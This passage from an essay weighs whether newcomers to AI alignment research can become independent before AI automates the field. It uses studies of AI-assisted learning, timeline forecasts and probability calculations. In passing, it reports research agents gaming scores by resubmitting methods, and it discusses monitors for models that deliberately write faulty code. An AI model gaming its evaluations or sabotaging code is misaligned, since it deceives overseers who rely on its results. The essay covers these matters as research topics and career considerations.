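The organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years (late 2027 to late 2030). Most of the technical ones also expected Connectors, who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. In a reply to a comment, MATS said that AI labs still want Iterators but expect AI to replace most of Iterators' skills in a few years, so they increasingly look for Iterators with "extreme research taste". These are predictions, and MATS said in the same reply that it hadn't formally checked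 how well its 2024 report had held up.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), Africa, who graded one of the two papers in the Kirgis study, predicted that AI would take over nearly all clearly specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He advised funders to stop paying for people mainly to do this work. He expected theoretical work to lag by another 6 to 12 months.

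Africa thinks the harder job is turning a vague concern into a question that someone can test. For example, a researcher might need to define "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to write a test for it and be confident that the test measures the right thing. He expected AI to help with this as a brainstorming partner, perhaps doubling what people can do, but not to replace their judgement within 18 months. He also says that Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, disagrees with him and sees a shortage of smart people to carry out the work as a key bottleneck. If Greenblatt is right, juniors who direct agents well will still be in demand.

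If employers follow Africa's advice, newcomers will lose the jobs in which they used to learn. A junior who ran a supervisor's experiments for a year was useful from the start, and could watch the supervisor choose and abandon projects. Once agents run the experiments, the supervisor gets much less in return for teaching. Agents may save supervisors some time, but they could use it to do more research instead of teaching more juniors.

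People also have to be better at checking research that looks finished. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. They are most worried about loosely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. A newcomer who misses such errors and approves the work adds nothing, and may make others more confident in it.

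### Does using AI slow down learning?

The clearest evidence comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers to complete two short tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged about four points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The AI group also didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes interacting with the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because it ran into more errors and had to fix them.

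How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
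| Had AI debug or check the code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who asked good questions might have learned more anyway.

The session took about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, so the study can't show what people would remember or be able to do after a year. It also used GPT-4o, an older model that answers questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because the user has even less reason to think about the problem. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding, which is consistent with that expectation.

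Learning a software library is very different from developing research taste. A researcher may not need to know a library if an AI agent will always handle it. But researchers still need to know how to debug, because a bug in an experiment can produce a false result that looks like a discovery. Those who can't find such bugs themselves still depend on someone else to find them.

AI could also help newcomers develop research taste faster. If agents cut each project from three months to one, a newcomer would get feedback on 12 ideas a year instead of four. She would learn from that feedback only if she had made the choices herself and expected a specific result. Chen and colleagues required their agents to write up each method and the reasons for it before seeing any result. She could do the same and add a prediction, which would show her how often her judgement was right.

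None of these studies followed people long enough to see whether they became better at choosing research questions. Experiments suggest that AI tools harm short-term learning. The tools may plausibly also help researchers by letting them test more ideas, but this is untested.

### One project, step by step

The newcomer in the earlier example wants to know whether a monitoring method catches a model that deliberately writes faulty code. This time she works with agents and has no supervisor to make the decisions.

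She first has to choose a precise question. An agent can survey the literature and suggest 20 versions of it in an afternoon, and some will be good. Both authors in the Kirgis study found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. She no longer practises searching for a gap in the literature or working out why her own poor ideas are poor. She still has to decide whether code that fails only on rare inputs counts as faulty, and whether her question is worth answering.

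Agents can then build nearly everything, including the faulty programs, the monitor and the tests. In a survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that when they programmed with AI, they read less documentation, stepped through less code to find errors, talked through fewer problems with peers, and lost track more often of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported solving hard problems independently about as much as before, so they may not feel that they are missing any practice. Our newcomer could easily overlook that her faulty programs are all longer than the sound ones, and that the monitor has only learned to detect length.

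Running the experiments takes even less of the new researcher's time. When four rented machines kept crashing in the Kirgis study, the agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. She loses little by not learning to fix such faults, but she does lose some practice at noticing odd results as they arrive and at deciding when to stop, which agents do badly. Both main Kirgis runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, although the agents' own reviews were still negative.

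Suppose the monitor flags 90% of the faulty programs and 5% of the sound ones. An agent can calculate these rates and write a confident paragraph about them. But if only 1% of real programs are faulty, 10,000 programs would produce 90 correct warnings and 495 false alarms, so about 85% of the warnings would be wrong. The agent could calculate that too if the researcher asked, but she has to realise that it matters, and she gets no practice at this if she accepts the agent's first interpretation. One of the Kirgis agents tried a few signals, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal could, which the author who graded it called "a huge leap".

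She also has to watch for results that come from cheating. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly resubmissions of the same method to get a luckier score. None of the 39 became the reported method for any failure, but the team had built a separate monitoring system to catch cheating, which a beginner working alone probably wouldn't have.

The workshop author described earlier took four months to write a paper. An agent can write one in hours, but the quality may be poor. Both agent-written papers in the Kirgis study exceeded the page limit, and one had no figures in its main text, compared with 15 in the human version. The newcomer can fix those faults, but she may miss the larger benefit of writing the paper herself, because trying to explain a result often exposes what is wrong with it.

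A mentor could check how well a new researcher understands her project by planting errors in it and asking her to find them. The mentor could change a label, leak some test data into the training set or swap two columns of results. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) uses a similar test, planting four small changes in code that participants wrote themselves or produced with AI. If the researcher can't find the errors, finishing the project hasn't made her independent.

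### Shorter or longer?

The optimistic view is that the training lag shrinks because AI reduces the work of carrying out research. The pessimistic view is that it grows because newcomers can contribute only research taste, which takes longest to learn and which they now get fewer paid chances to practise. The undergraduate's 30-month timeline from earlier shows how much depends on the period of supervised work. All of the changes to her timeline in the rows below are assumptions. In the last three rows, AI halves the time she spends on practice projects, the small project for mentors and her first independent project, while learning the basics, applying and the fellowship still take seven months.

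| Scenario | Projects (months) | Supervised work (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original timeline | 11 | 12 | 30 |
| Supervised work takes as long as before | 5.5 | 12 | 24.5 |
| Supervised work takes half as long | 5.5 | 6 | 18.5 |
| Supervised work takes twice as long | 5.5 | 24 | 36.5 |

The tools save her 5.5 months on projects. If the higher standard or slower learning adds more than that to her supervised work, she becomes independent later than she would have without AI. She might also be unable to find supervised work, in which case faster projects wouldn't help much.

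The machine-learning PhD graduate is in a better position because she already knows how to choose projects. Halving her project time cuts her total from 10–16 months to 5.5–11.5. This fits what employers told MATS about senior engineers. AI probably widens the gap between people who arrive with research judgement and people who don't.

The evidence that AI research tools shorten a beginner's time to a first result is stronger than the evidence that they shorten the time to independence. Beginners could plausibly learn faster than before if they make predictions, question the agent's work and have a good mentor, but those who hand over every step could finish several projects and still be unable to choose the next one. A fellowship paper is therefore even weaker evidence of independence than it was before agents could do most of the work.

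### When should people stop training?

At some point, AI may do alignment research well enough that training another person is no longer worthwhile. It's hard to say which achievement would show this, because AI can replace one part of the job years before another. The results on the ten alignment failures are already a good reason not to train people solely to improve scores on established benchmarks. There is still reason to train people for other work, because agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, which would make each attempt much slower to test.

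AI can already do some of this work on models more capable than itself. In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The test covered only the same ten failures. If an AI system could also find the important failures in its successor, and not just fix those on a list, the case for training people would be much weaker.

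OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If it did both well in alignment research, it would be doing what independent researchers do. But OpenAI used its own metrics to judge that it had reached its earlier "intern" goal, so people choosing a career would benefit from outside evidence on whether it reaches this one.

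A larger version of the Kirgis experiment would be more convincing. Agents could work on 20 unpublished alignment questions, including theoretical ones, and experts could judge the papers without knowing whether people or AI had written them. The agents should also have to identify which of their papers are good before the experts judge them, because if a system writes 100 papers and five are valuable, someone otherwise has to find those five.

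Forecasts about which skills AI will lack deserve some caution. Before the Kirgis experiments, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents handled almost all the errors they encountered. Taste could improve unexpectedly too. Africa himself suggests it might be a product of general reasoning and search, which could improve suddenly.

Stopping too early is also a risk. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, automated alignment research could look complete while containing a serious mistake, and people with years of research experience would be best able to find it. *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that AI's work is also hard to evaluate in other sciences and in research on making AI more capable, so companies have strong reasons to solve the problem. But mistakes in those fields may do less harm, and the solutions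 could come too late for alignment.

The right time to stop training also depends on how far along someone is. A beginner with 30 months of training ahead has to rely on a forecast of when AI will be able to do the job, because waiting until it can would waste much of that time. Someone two months from independence would lose little by finishing, and could soon help check the quality of the AI's research.

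## The argument that new entrants arrive too late

In 2022 Chris Leong pointed out that building a movement takes a long time to produce results. Someone has to plan a training programme, improve it and expand it, and its graduates then have to advance in their careers. Suppose an organiser takes 18 months to set up and expand a fellowship, and the first full class then needs 30 months to become independent, like the undergraduate in the earlier timelines. Its members would be ready four years after the organiser started. The 18 months is a guess, but with any realistic figure the organiser waits longer than the students do.

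A person deciding whether to enter the field faces only the second part of that delay. The argument against entering now has four premises:

1. A newcomer takes L years to become independent.
2. AI arrives in less than L years.
3. Only independent work matters.
4. Only work done before AI arrives matters.

If all four premises are true, entering the field now does little. The first two are about dates, so they can be checked against forecasts of AI progress. The other two are about which work is valuable.

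The earlier timelines suggest an L of about 2.5 years for a new graduate working full time. This could fall to about 1.5 years if AI tools speed up both her projects and her supervised work. L is about four years for an engineer who starts part time, which matches the organiser's four-year wait in the example, and about one year for a recent machine-learning PhD graduate.

### What each forecast dates

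Forecasters mean different things by the arrival of AI, which partly explains why their dates differ. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts several milestones in order. The first is the automated coder, which exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in August.

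An automated coder wouldn't necessarily make alignment researchers redundant, because someone would still have to choose the questions. The group's next milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, fits the argument better. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect this milestone in 2027. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A superhuman researcher could presumably write code too, so the August forecasts for the automated coder are probably out of date.

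Metaculus, a forecasting website, publishes forecasts of when two kinds of general AI will be publicly announced. The "weakly general" system must pass a few set tests, including a fairly easy Turing test. The stronger one must pass harder tests and control a robot. Because both forecasts are for the announcement date, a company could have either system earlier and keep it private.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, forecasts transformative AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a milestone he chose for planning. He defines it as AI that would be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned and would be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He told Rob Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that he regards this as the deadline for alignment, which makes it the best match for premise 2. It could come well after a superhuman AI researcher, because Ord thinks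 a brilliant system trained inside a data centre might need between six months and 20 years of further experience to do some senior jobs well.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel defines AGI differently. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can anyone score the AGI 2027 forecast?"), the panel's AGI has to outperform a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. AI could plausibly take over alignment research well before meeting that standard. Lee contrasts the panel with an investor's annual report that predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to tell for certain whether the prediction came true.

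Paul Christiano gave one of the shortest forecasts in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has shortened his estimate for human-level AI from five to ten years in December 2025 to two or three in October 2026. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* also reports that he has admitted using urgent language partly to make governments take the subject seriously. His co-founder Shane Legg has raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

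| Forecaster | What arrives | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brendan Halstead, AI Futures Project | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | August 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Christiano, speaking to Patel | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | November 2026 |
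| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | Median September 2027, middle half September 2026 to November 2029 | October 2026 |
| Metaculus | General AI | Median November 2030, middle half March 2028 to October 2036 | October 2026 |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
| Ord, in Forethought | Transformative AI | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, in Lee | AGI | Median 2050 | April–May 2026 |

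Several of these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible, and Christiano's one-in-three estimate is also for a world without deliberate slowing. Neither includes the chance that governments or companies step in, so both are somewhat earlier than a forecast of what will really happen would be.

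At the end of October 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI was June 2033, according to the page of a related question by Anthony (2020). Over the following year, it moved more than two and a half years earlier. With an L of four years, someone who entered in October 2025 would have expected to become independent well before general AI, while someone who enters in December 2026 would become independent at about the median date.

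### Why some forecasts shortened in November

The biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's new dates was an 11-week study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports METR's conclusion that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026.

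Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a much larger speed-up for researchers. AI improves through larger training runs as well as better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, all the extra progress has to come from algorithms, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as research advances.

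Anthropic staff who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with it, which is close to Cotra's figure. If better AI speeds up research, which then produces better AI, her naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But staff may overestimate their own productivity, and the calculation would change a lot if computing power mattered more than researchers' work.

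Lifland and colleagues extended the trend in several ways. Projecting improvements in AI's research taste gave a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, and projecting staff's own productivity estimates gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their earlier model did not predict the acceleration. Even in its most aggressive version, a speed-up this large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. That failure is a good reason to shorten the forecasts, but it also makes the model's new dates less trustworthy.

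METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR's estimate is for "well specified tasks". This matters for premise 2 because the AI agents in the Kirgis experiments had most trouble with questions that weren't well specified.

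Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI is much less capable at real work than influential forecasts imply. OpenAI's internal data show that the length of research tasks its AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 had predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures of the same quality. He and METR could both be right if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, or if AI is improving faster on clearly defined tasks than on messy ones.

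Other forecasters have shortened their dates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. But he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows AI down.

Past accuracy favours the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions about the previous 18 months. Nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated it most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. This makes the panel's 2050 forecast less credible, though 18 months of benchmark results are a weak test of a decades-long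 forecast.

### How to calculate the chance of being in time

Few of these forecasters would say that AI will definitely arrive before a certain date, so Premise 2 is better treated as a probability. Let S(t) be the chance that AI has not arrived t years from now. A newcomer who takes L years to become independent will do so in time with probability S(L). Premise 2 is more likely true than false only if L is longer than the forecast's median time until AI arrives.

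Ord applies the same reasoning as Leong to writing books. He thinks a book takes about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so he values a book at 80% of what it would otherwise be worth. He includes training students in AI safety among the other projects that take years to have an effect. The loss in value from the delay looks modest because he expects transformative AI later than Leong does.

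The chance of being in time doesn't show how much time the newcomer would then have. She can do independent work in a given month only if she is already independent and AI still hasn't arrived. Adding up the chances for every month after L gives the average amount of independent work she can expect. In continuous time, that sum becomes an integral:

Expected independent years before arrival = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = L to infinity

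Suppose someone enters the field in December 2026 and AI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the following three years. Then S(t), the chance that AI has not arrived after t years, is 1 − t/3 for the first three years and zero afterwards. If L is 1.5 years, she has a 50% chance of becoming independent before AI arrives. S(t) then falls steadily to zero over the next 1.5 years, so her expected time as an independent researcher before AI arrives is the area of a triangle, ½ × 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.375 years. If L is four years, AI is certain to arrive before she becomes independent.

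Suppose instead that the risk of arrival is the same every year. If the median is m years, S(t) is 2^(−t/m), and the expected time is S(L) × m ÷ ln 2. The yearly risk is 29% if the median is two years and 11% if it is six.

| Arrival of AI | L = 1.5 years | L = 2.5 years | L = 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at any time in 3 years | 50%, 0.375 years | 17%, 0.04 years | 0%, 0 years |
| Constant yearly risk, median 2 years | 59%, 1.7 years | 42%, 1.2 years | 25%, 0.7 years |
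| Constant yearly risk, median 6 years | 84%, 7.3 years | 75%, 6.5 years | 63%, 5.5 years |

The percentages are the chances of becoming independent in time. The years are averages that count people who are too late as zero, so people who are in time have more years on average than the table shows. In the first row, someone with an L of 1.5 years who becomes independent in time has an average of 0.75 years left.

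### The long tail

The first two rows have similar medians, 1.5 and two years, but give very different results for someone who takes four years. The difference remains even when the medians are equal. If AI were equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four years, the median would also be two years. Someone with an L of 1.5 would then have a 63% chance of being in time, slightly better than under a constant yearly risk, but only 0.8 expected years instead of 1.7. Someone with an L of four would have no chance, instead of 25%.

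The extra time comes from the possibility that AI arrives much later than its median date. Under a constant yearly risk, the expected wait for AI doesn't shrink as time passes, so anyone who becomes independent before AI arrives still has an average of 2.9 years ahead if the median is two years, or 8.7 if it is six, however long their training took. In the last row, half of the 5.5 years for a four-year L comes from after December 2036. Counting only the first ten years would cut the total from 5.5 years to 2.7 for a four-year L, and from 7.3 years to 4.6 for a 1.5-year L.

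Assuming a constant risk simplifies the arithmetic, but it is a somewhat odd thing to believe. If progress is accelerating, the risk should be higher in 2028 than in 2027. If AI still hasn't arrived by 2035, that would be a good reason to think something is harder than expected, and the risk should fall. Real forecasts tend to have long tails. Metaculus puts a quarter of its probability for general AI after October 2036, and Ord gives transformative AI a one in ten chance of taking more than 100 years.

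Uncertainty about L matters too, and it generally helps the newcomer. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next three years, and she is equally likely to need 1.5 years or four to become independent. She then has a 25% chance of becoming independent in time and can expect 0.19 years of work, or a little over two months. Using the average L of 2.75 years would give her only an 8% chance and about four days. A published average can therefore understate the prospects of people who learn unusually fast.

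The calculations also assume that everyone who enters eventually becomes independent. If only half do, all the chances and expected times halve.

### What a slowdown would change

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". A one-year delay, for example, would make a large difference to someone who is close to being in time. If AI was equally likely to arrive at any time in the next three years, the delay would shift that range to between one and four years from now.

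| L | Without a slowdown | With a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 50%, 0.375 years | 83%, 1.04 years |
| 2.5 years | 17%, 0.04 years | 50%, 0.375 years |
| 4 years | 0%, 0 years | 0%, 0 years |

Delaying AI by a year has the same effect as shortening training by a year, provided people keep training during the delay. The person with an L of 1.5 years gains only eight months of expected work from a 12-month delay, because she spends some of the extra time finishing her training. Someone who needs four years of training gains nothing, because she becomes independent just as the last possible arrival date passes.

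Starting soon matters more than how companies slow down. If AI hasn't arrived after two years of work at half speed, the slowdown will have delayed it by a year, as a full one-year pause would. With the half-speed slowdown, someone with an L of 1.5 years would have a 75% chance of becoming productive before AI arrives, and about 1.02 expected years of productive work. With a full one-year pause starting in December 2027, her chance would be 67%, because AI might arrive before the pause started, but her expected time would still be about a year.

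This delay isn't certain. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to the Indian Express. By early December, Amodei had published a second essay proposing legislation, and OpenAI had suggested a way to measure progress and agreed to some form of outside evaluators inside the company. thezvi's *AI #197* covers these steps and OpenAI's release of a new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Better measurement could make a slowdown easier to enforce but doesn't delay anything by itself.

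AI development may eventually slow without any agreement, but Christiano doesn't expect this to happen soon enough to help newcomers. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Toronto there was no evidence of a slowdown coming in the next four years.

Readers can reasonably add a year of delay to the forecasts from Christiano and the AI Futures Project, since both assume no slowdown. Adding it to the Metaculus dates could count the same delay twice, because people forecasting a real announcement should already have considered the chance of a slowdown.

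### When the first two premises hold

The same method gives approximate results for the published forecasts. The table assumes a constant yearly risk for three of them, with a median of one year for the superhuman AI researcher, a one in three risk each year for Christiano, and a median of 24 years for the expert panel. For general AI on Metaculus, it interpolates linearly between the published quartiles. Ord's row uses his 10% chance within three years and 20% within five, adjusted for the months since he wrote.

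| Forecast | L = 1.5 years | L = 2.5 years | L = 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher | 35% | 18% | 6% |
| Christiano, superintelligence | 54% | 36% | 20% |
| Metaculus, general AI | 73% | 64% | 50% |
| Ord, transformative AI | Over 90% | About 90% | Just over 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, AGI | 96% | 93% | 89% |

The first half of the argument is strongest for a beginner who accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast. With an L of 2.5 years, she has less than a one in five chance of becoming independent before a superhuman AI researcher exists. On Christiano's forecast her chance is 36%, which is still less than even but too large to ignore. A new training programme that takes four years to produce independent researchers has poor odds of producing them in time on either forecast, so Leong's concern about movement-building is better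 supported than it was in 2022.

The argument fails under both Ord's forecast and the panel's, even for someone who takes four years to become independent. Under the Metaculus forecast for general AI, that person has about an even chance of being ready in time, and anyone faster probably will be. The weakly general system could arrive before any of these beginners becomes independent, but a system can pass a few set tests without being able to do alignment research.

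To claim that a newcomer will *almost certainly* be late, one needs a forecast that puts AI even earlier or gives almost no chance of a late arrival. For a newcomer's chance of being in time to fall below 10%, L must be more than 2.7 years if AI is sure to arrive within three years, or more than 6.6 years if the yearly risk is constant and the median arrival is in two years.

Experienced researchers have better odds on every forecast. If the median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher is one year away, a machine-learning PhD graduate who needs one year of training has a 50% chance of becoming independent in time, or 71% if AI tools cut her training to six months. A one-year slowdown that began immediately would give her enough time on either schedule, but it would only raise the chance for a beginner who needs 2.5 years from 18% to 35%.

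## Whether work before independence, or after 2030, still counts

On the shortest forecasts, a beginner who needs 2.5 years of training will probably not become independent before AI arrives. Entering the field could still be worthwhile if people can use her work as a trainee, or if there is still work for her after AI arrives. The argument excludes both possibilities, because premise 3 counts only independent work and premise 4 counts only work done before AI arrives.

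### What supervised contributors produce

Supervised contributors run experiments, build evaluations (tests of what a model can or will do), write research software and repeat other people's experiments to check the results. Suppose a trainee repeats an experiment on a monitor that seemed to catch faulty code, and finds that the monitor only detects whether a program is long. Every team that was planning to use the monitor benefits from this finding, even though her supervisor chose the question.

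The subliminal learning result is an example of useful work by fellows, because it matters to anyone who trains one model on another's output. Most fellows' papers probably matter far less. MATS's record of papers shows which fellows published, but not whether anyone used their work.

Some trainees are useful very quickly. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) includes career histories of people who trained in the field. Max Nadeau had three weeks to learn the material before he helped teach a machine-learning bootcamp at Redwood Research, which led to an internship there. Adam Kaufman did his MATS fellowship at Redwood, took time off from university and has worked there since. Bergal chose these examples herself, so they don't show how common such careers are.

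Marius Hobbhahn used his 2023 MATS fellowship to develop a research agenda and find the first members of Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception. He says Apollo wouldn't exist without MATS. But he had paused a machine-learning PhD to attend and chose the problem himself, so his case is better evidence for the value of fellowships than for the value of supervised work.

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development, complains in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that people often count a project only if they can finish it before their median date for AI. She thinks they should add up the value it produces over time, including before it is finished. People who ask her for career advice often assume that a PhD is out of the question, as if a student could do nothing useful before graduating.

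The undergraduate in the earlier timelines starts contributing under supervision in month 10 and becomes independent in month 30. If AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next three years, she can expect 0.74 years of supervised work and 0.04 years of independent work. If a supervised year is worth a fifth of an independent year, nearly four-fifths of her expected contribution comes from the supervised work, which premise 3 ignores. If AI instead has a constant yearly chance of arriving, with a median of six years, that share is 4%.

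Premise 3 therefore distorts the result most on the short forecasts, the ones that make late entry look hopeless. But her total contribution on the three-year forecast still equals only about ten weeks of independent work.

### When a junior adds to total output

A junior also takes up a supervisor's time. She adds to the team's output only if her work is worth more than what the supervisor would otherwise have done. If she works H hours, each worth a fraction r of a supervisor's hour, and needs s hours of supervision, the condition is:

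rH > s

Suppose a new employee works 40 hours a week. For the first 12 weeks, each of her hours is worth 5% of her supervisor's, so she produces the equivalent of two supervisor hours a week. The supervisor spends four hours a week teaching her and correcting her mistakes, so the team ends up 24 hours behind. Over the next 36 weeks, her hours are worth 15% and she needs two hours of help a week, so the team gains four hours a week, or 144 in total. After 48 weeks, the team is 120 hours ahead. These numbers are assumptions, but they show how a good hire can look like a mistake after three months.

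Fellowships have a lower break-even point because mentors give each fellow little time. A full-time fellow works about 400 hours in ten weeks and gets five hours of meetings, so the fellowship breaks even if a fellow's hour is worth 1.25% of the mentor's. If the mentor also spends an hour a week reading drafts, this rises to 3.75%. But mentors can't keep cutting their hours without becoming less useful. According to the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, the mentors who provided less value generally had very little time for their fellows or less experience of mentoring.

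Research managers can provide some of the help instead. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the median fellow reported getting 10% more done because of them. Fellows also thought their research taste had improved by an average of 1.35 points out of ten. If that is roughly right, mentors train fellows as well as producing results with them, and 24 hours of a supervisor's time may be very well spent on someone who later leads a team.

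The condition compares having a junior with having nobody. But when supervisors are scarce, a programme that rejects one applicant usually accepts another, so a newcomer adds only what she contributes beyond what the other applicant would have. Supervisors can also compare her with an AI agent. If an agent could run the same experiments with one hour of supervision, a junior who needs two must justify the extra hour by contributing something the agent can't, such as noticing that the monitor only detects length. Premise 3 is false now, but it could become true for people who do only routine work.

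### Work during and after AI's arrival

Premise 4 treats AI's arrival as a deadline, but Ord describes it as gradual in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He compares it to hikers climbing into a cloud, who can't say exactly when they entered it but can later all agree that they are above it. He thinks it is "already getting a bit misty". Researchers may spend months or years working with AI that can do much, but not all, of their job.

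They could have a huge amount to check during that time. Benjamin Todd told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that once AI can do AI research, each company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers. If 2,500 people, roughly the highest estimate for fellowship graduates in 2026, did nothing but check one company's AI researchers, each would have 4,000 to check. AI systems would have to do most of the checking, with people deciding which results needed a closer look.

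People may also need to keep some decisions for themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a period in which society faces hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, and argues that people can't always leave them to future AI systems. Many of these decisions, such as how to respond to new weapons, aren't about alignment. But a company that lets an AI system decide whether that system is safe enough to train its successor has already assumed the system can be trusted.

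If people can usefully check AI's research for a year after a superhuman AI researcher appears, that year improves a beginner's chances as much as an immediate one-year slowdown would.

The period when people can use human-level AI before something much more capable replaces it is likely to be shortest if AI arrives early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives two reasons. First, AI will probably speed up software research before it speeds up chip production, and software can improve faster. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, AI will arrive later and progress more slowly afterwards. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, this period may be short.

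A beginner might not be able to use the extra time anyway. A commenter on Bergal's post, who expects AI to outperform top experts in 2028, thinks that about half of the people who start in the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research. Someone else replied that nobody needs five years of experience to contribute, especially with AI to fill the gaps. The discussion then turned to managing AI agents, a job that another agent could soon do as well as a person who knows little about AI safety. Premise 4 is therefore weaker against experienced researchers than against beginners.

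AI may also arrive well after 2030, in which case work in the early 2030s counts even if premise 4 is true. Ord warns that by then other companies could be in the lead and the core technologies could be different. Large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote his Forethought essay. Specialising in the details of current models is therefore risky for someone training for late arrival. Learning to choose a good question and test it properly will probably stay useful for longer.

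### Which arrival date should a newcomer plan for?

Ryan Kidd noticed that many newcomers became convinced that AI was coming soon and immediately dropped everything to work on projects that might pay off in time. He doubted that many of them had enough experience to make much difference. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, Kidd (2023) suggested an exercise instead:

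1. Write down how likely you think AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. For each date, write down what you would do if you were certain of it.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe.
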